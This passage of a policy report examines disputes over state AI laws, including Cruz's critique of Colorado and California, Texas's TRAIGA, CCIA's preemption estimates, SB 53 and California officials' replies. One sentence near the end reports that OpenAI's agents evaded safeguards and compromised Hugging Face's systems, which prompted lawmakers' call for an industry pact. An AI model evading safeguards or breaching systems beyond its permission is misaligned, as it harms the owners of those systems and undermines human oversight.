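Cruz's criticism was stronger against Colorado's 2024 law, which he said "turns AI into the left's DEI police", a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The law requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, in areas such as housing, hiring and health care, to prevent algorithmic discrimination and disclose the systems' role in major decisions. Cruz said it demanded audits to make sure that outcomes met diversity goals. That overstates the requirement, since preventing discrimination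 does not mean meeting a diversity target.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, raised the serious objection behind this claim in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He pointed out that Colorado's law covers *disparate impact*, meaning a system can break the law if its results disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a hiring model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group because it favors people with unbroken work histories. A developer worried about liability might adjust the model until the groups had similar success rates. Critics see this as building a political goal into the software, while supporters see it as applying ordinary discrimination law to a new tool.

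Some Democrats had doubts about the law too. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, called a special session in 2025 partly over its "costly implementation", and legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Polis later told an interviewer that he generally agreed with the White House's plan to preempt state AI laws, according to The American Conservative. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits Trump's December 2025 executive order with helping to narrow or roll back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

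California has a rule that resembles Colorado's more than SB 53 does. The American Conservative cites a 2025 measure that bars employers from using automated decision systems that discriminate. If Cruz was thinking of that rule, his complaint has some connection to California law. But the rule applies to employment decisions and doesn't regulate the opinions AI companies' models express, so "mandating that AI be 'woke'" is still a poor description of it.

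Cruz's own party wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which Abbott signed in June 2025. It also prohibits discrimination by AI systems, but it requires proof of intent, and unequal results alone are not enough. Engine describes the law's duties for developers as narrow and notes that only the state attorney general can enforce it. TRAIGA also creates a regulatory sandbox, as Cruz proposed doing for federal rules three months later. The contrast with Colorado's law supports Cruz's view that states disagree about discrimination by AI. But TRAIGA is also an example of Republicans regulating AI, and Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found that lawmakers of both parties were still doing so in June 2026.

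### The race with China

Cruz's economic argument relies on a comparison with Europe. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributes the gap to shale energy and technology, and blames Europe's technology losses on "heavy-handed" rules that required approval in advance. He argues that if the United States makes the same mistake with AI, China could win and spread its surveillance and political control.

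The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from regulation, and Cruz himself names energy as another cause. It also applies less well to SB 53, which requires no advance approval, than it would have to SB 1047, which included a release ban.

In November 2025, CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. It assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20 percent at the professional services firms that sell to the government. CCIA puts the productivity gain from using AI at 15 percent, so the overall gain would be 3 percent, or $39 billion on $1.3 trillion of contracts. The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a projection from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and counts 17.3 percent of the added GDP as federal revenue.

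The second step is seriously flawed because CCIA credits preemption with the entire effect that Penn Wharton estimated AI would have on the economy. The calculation works only if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws stayed in force. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the added revenue would be about $56 billion. Another CCIA estimate put the total benefit of preemption at up to $269 billion, less than half of the roughly $560 billion in this calculation. Neither estimate measures what SB 53 costs a developer.

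That cost is probably small for the companies involved. Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 writes into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* also notes that some of the requirements were already standard in the industry. The law mostly requires paperwork about safety work that the companies say they already do. Illinois's annual audits may be more expensive.

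The companies were divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it said it preferred a federal standard. Its support is evidence that a leading developer could accept the law, but a company that already publishes safety plans also gains when its rivals have to do the same. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation". After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI praised the law for leaving a way to harmonize it with federal rules.

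Trade groups were more hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*, and CCIA joined a coalition letter against it. Some of CCIA's objections had little to do with the burden on industry as a whole. It complained that SB 53 overlooks dangerous models from smaller developers and doesn't make clear whether a company is responsible for models that outsiders have modified.

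Supporters of preemption have a better argument than CCIA's numbers. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that national policies in the 1990s gave internet companies the certainty to grow, and that Congress has long overridden state rules that obstruct national industries such as aviation and railroads. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks only for a temporary override while Congress writes a lasting framework. On this view, SB 53's own cost matters less than what other states might add to it. AI companies had the same worry in September 2025, when *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that they opposed the bill as a first step down a "slippery slope".

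That worry has some support, because Illinois and New York have since gone beyond California's template in places. But New York also softened its original law considerably, largely to align it with California's.

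## How California officials answered

The bluntest reply to Cruz came from Newsom's office on 18 September 2025, two days after his remarks at the Politico summit. The headline of its press release, *Californication of AI?*, told Cruz to "be quiet". Newsom said members of Congress "should probably sit this one out", and his office also quoted a former chief financial officer of Tesla, who called Cruz "all hat and no cattle". The occasion was a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing that day on the "Californication" of AI regulation, meaning the spread of California's rules to other states. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, warned against "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025).

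Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, had already responded to the summit remarks, telling SFGATE that Cruz "doesn't know what he is talking about" and that blocking California's consumer protection laws would put the public at risk (Council, 2025, *California's control over tech is scaring Republicans*).

Neither reply defended SB 53. The press release listed California laws on sexual deepfakes, AI watermarks, performers' digital likenesses, robocall scams and election deepfakes. It left out SB 53, which Newsom had not yet signed.

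The governor's office answered mainly with figures about the AI industry. California had 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the Bay Area received 51 percent of the money that American AI start-ups raised on Carta, a platform for managing company shares, while New York State received 11 percent. California also had 15.7 percent of the country's AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent for Texas.

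These figures show that the AI industry is thriving in California and that the state's earlier AI laws had not driven it away. They cannot show that SB 53 is harmless, because they cover a period before it took effect and many of them concern start-ups, which SB 53 mostly does not regulate.

Opponents had no better evidence of harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, predicted that SB 53 would drive investment and jobs to other states, Biometric Update reported. But Wiener has said the law covers companies that do business in California, so a developer could not escape it just by moving its headquarters to Texas. Neil Chilson works at the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank that backed Cruz's SANDBOX Act. He thought SB 53 would not necessarily obstruct innovation in the short term but that its long-term effect was harder to predict, according to the Times of San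 Diego (2025).

### Congress had not acted

California officials most often argued that states had to regulate AI because Congress had not. In May 2025, 35 California legislators, including three Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the House's ten-year moratorium. They said that without federal legislation, states "must retain their constitutional authority to protect their citizens", as IVN reported in *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who led the letter and chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said the legislature would do nothing to "tank an industry that is so important to our economy".

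California Democrats in the House of Representatives made the same case in a letter to Cruz, Cantwell and the Senate's two party leaders on 5 June 2025 (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). They objected to stopping states from enforcing their laws "without any meaningful federal alternative". They also rejected the idea that safeguards would make the United States lose its lead in AI, arguing that people would be more willing to use a technology they trusted.

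Wiener mentioned Cruz by name on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He described the moratorium as an attempt to ban state regulation without replacing it with federal rules, and compared it with earlier failures in Congress. In 2018 California passed a data privacy law and a net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, but seven years later Congress had passed no equivalent of either.

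Wiener repeated the argument in Washington in February 2026, this time against the Trump administration and Republican leaders in general. He called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had answered this argument in May 2025. He said that nobody believed AI should go unregulated, that regulating it was Congress's job, and that nobody wanted the moratorium to last the full ten years. But the moratorium would have run until 2035 even if Congress had never written the federal rules he wanted.

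Wiener's podcast hosts, both law scholars, raised a harder objection. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota thought states could reasonably regulate how landlords or employers use AI. But he said the way a company builds a frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, so Congress seemed the natural body to decide. Wiener agreed that a working federal government would be ideal and accepted that Congress has the power to take over regulation of the field. He also called a patchwork of 50 different regulations "not ideal", which comes close to Cruz's complaint. He wanted states to coordinate their laws, as New York and Illinois later largely did. He worried that Congress would pass a "watered-down" law and use it to override state laws.

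Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas asked about a possible double standard. California objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders, yet some supporters of bills like SB 53 openly hoped the bills would have nationwide effects. Wiener replied that imprisoning someone for helping a person get an abortion is very different from setting rules for a company that does business in California. That is a reasonable defense of California's power to regulate these companies, but it doesn't address a Texan's objection to living with the results of a law that California's legislators wrote.

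The argument from federal inaction worked best against the moratorium. It is much weaker against the kind of bill Cruz was negotiating in September 2026, which would itself have been federal action.

### California's claim to lead

Newsom also argued that California had a special duty to regulate AI because so many leading AI companies were there. *We have no peers* reports that he said in late September 2025 that this gave the state "a sense of responsibility and accountability to lead". He said California supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". Wiener similarly argued that a state so dominant in innovation should also lead on safety.

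Kevin Kiley, then a Republican representing California in the House, rejected this at the "Californication" hearing. He acknowledged his state's "breathtaking innovation", but called it "a fairly fantastical notion" that California was the right body to regulate a technology whose creators largely did not understand how it worked. Taken alone, that is also an argument against regulation by Congress. Kiley made a stronger point when he said there was a "very real" risk of California driving AI policy for the entire country, which he wanted a national framework to prevent.

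Being close to the companies helps California's legislators find expert advice. The working group whose report shaped SB 53 included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who also runs a start-up. But Congress can consult the same experts, and where the companies have their offices doesn't settle who should make rules for the whole country.

### SB 53 as a national standard

When he signed SB 53 on 29 September, Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while no federal standards existed. If Congress adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he wanted California to align its law with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the legislature to keep SB 53's "high bar" when it did.

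Newsom therefore shared part of Cruz's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but he wanted federal rules to be at least as protective as California's. The moratorium would not have met that condition, and neither would a weak federal law that replaced SB 53.

Scott Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but not the only one or the last. By then he was running for the congressional seat held by Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, which his campaign published in May 2026, says that "transparency is not enough" and goes much further than SB 53. It calls for a federal AI safety regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks on compliance and steep fines. If a company repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, a court could order it to stop development until it complied.

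California moved beyond SB 53 in one respect when Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said SB 53's biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to govern a national market, GovTech reported. Wiener's platform supports opponents' suspicion that he saw SB 53 as a first step. But the further steps he proposed were federal, so they would not have added to the patchwork of state laws.

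### Whether states could go further than Congress

Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, wanted states to keep the power to exceed any federal standard. On 21 November 2025, he wrote to the four party leaders in Congress that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). He was responding to efforts to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and he did not write to Cruz. Unlike Newsom's September press release, Bonta's letter cited California's new frontier AI law as an example of what preemption would undermine.

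Bonta opposed preemption through both legislation and regulation. He signed a joint letter against the House moratorium in the spring of 2025 (KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*) and another against the defense bill proposal in November (The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI laws*, 2025). In December he joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting to possible Federal Communications Commission rules that would override state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

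A federal minimum standard would protect people in states with no AI law of their own, but it would not give Cruz the single standard he wants. Newsom left more room for a deal in his signing message by offering to align California's law with a strong federal one, though he did not say whether California should then give up the power to set stricter rules.

In September 2026 Senator Scott Wiener joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in an appeal to AI companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the five legislators asked frontier developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development that outside parties could verify. The statement does not mention Cruz or take a position on floors and ceilings. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety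 Pact* (2026), from Wiener's office, the appeal followed reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The legislators wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They still wanted state and federal action, but thought AI was advancing faster than governments could respond. Their view makes it harder to present SB 53 as a sufficient national standard, because the law gives California no power to make a company slow down.

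### The replies to Trump's executive order

California officials aimed their criticism of the December 2025 executive order at Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, not at Cruz. Newsom accused the two men of "running a con", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025). Bauer-Kahan called the order a "dangerous attack on states' constitutional authority". State senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, expected it to cause "massive confusion". For example, the order exempted child safety laws, but he could not tell whether the exemption covered a chatbot law he had co-written, since only part of that law concerned children.

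The White House explicitly targeted SB 53, which Cruz had not done in his 2025 speeches. *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (The New Republic, 2025) reported that a draft of its executive order called the law a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Wiener replied that a president "can't nullify state law by executive order", which is correct. He also questioned whether Congress could ban state AI laws without a federal scheme to replace them, a point on which legal scholars disagree.

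Bonta was more cautious. His office had sued the Trump administration 49 times that year, but he said it was too early to decide whether to sue over the order. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said.

### Divisions among Californians

In 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They complained that the bill focused on extreme, hypothetical dangers and largely ignored existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills.

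SB 53 at least partly won over several of the critics. Khanna called it a "strong start" and said the revisions avoided "excessive liability" for developers. Lofgren found it "less than perfect", but told the news outlet NOTUS that many people in the industry considered it much better than New York's original bill. Pelosi, who had also opposed SB 1047, said the new law had moved "much closer to what we wanted". They had objected partly to state regulation of the subject, but SB 53's milder content changed their response.

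The state's Republicans in the House wanted Congress to take over AI regulation, and Kiley and Issa argued for this at the September 2025 hearing. Most members there agreed that some federal regulation was necessary, according to Miller (2025) in *US House panel divided on 'Californication' of AI regulation, blocking state laws*, but several had deep misgivings about a total moratorium.

Obernolte went furthest in turning that position into legislation. His June 2026 draft with Trahan would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, a description that fits SB 53. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause, in a campaign led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican (Senator Michael Moore's office's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).
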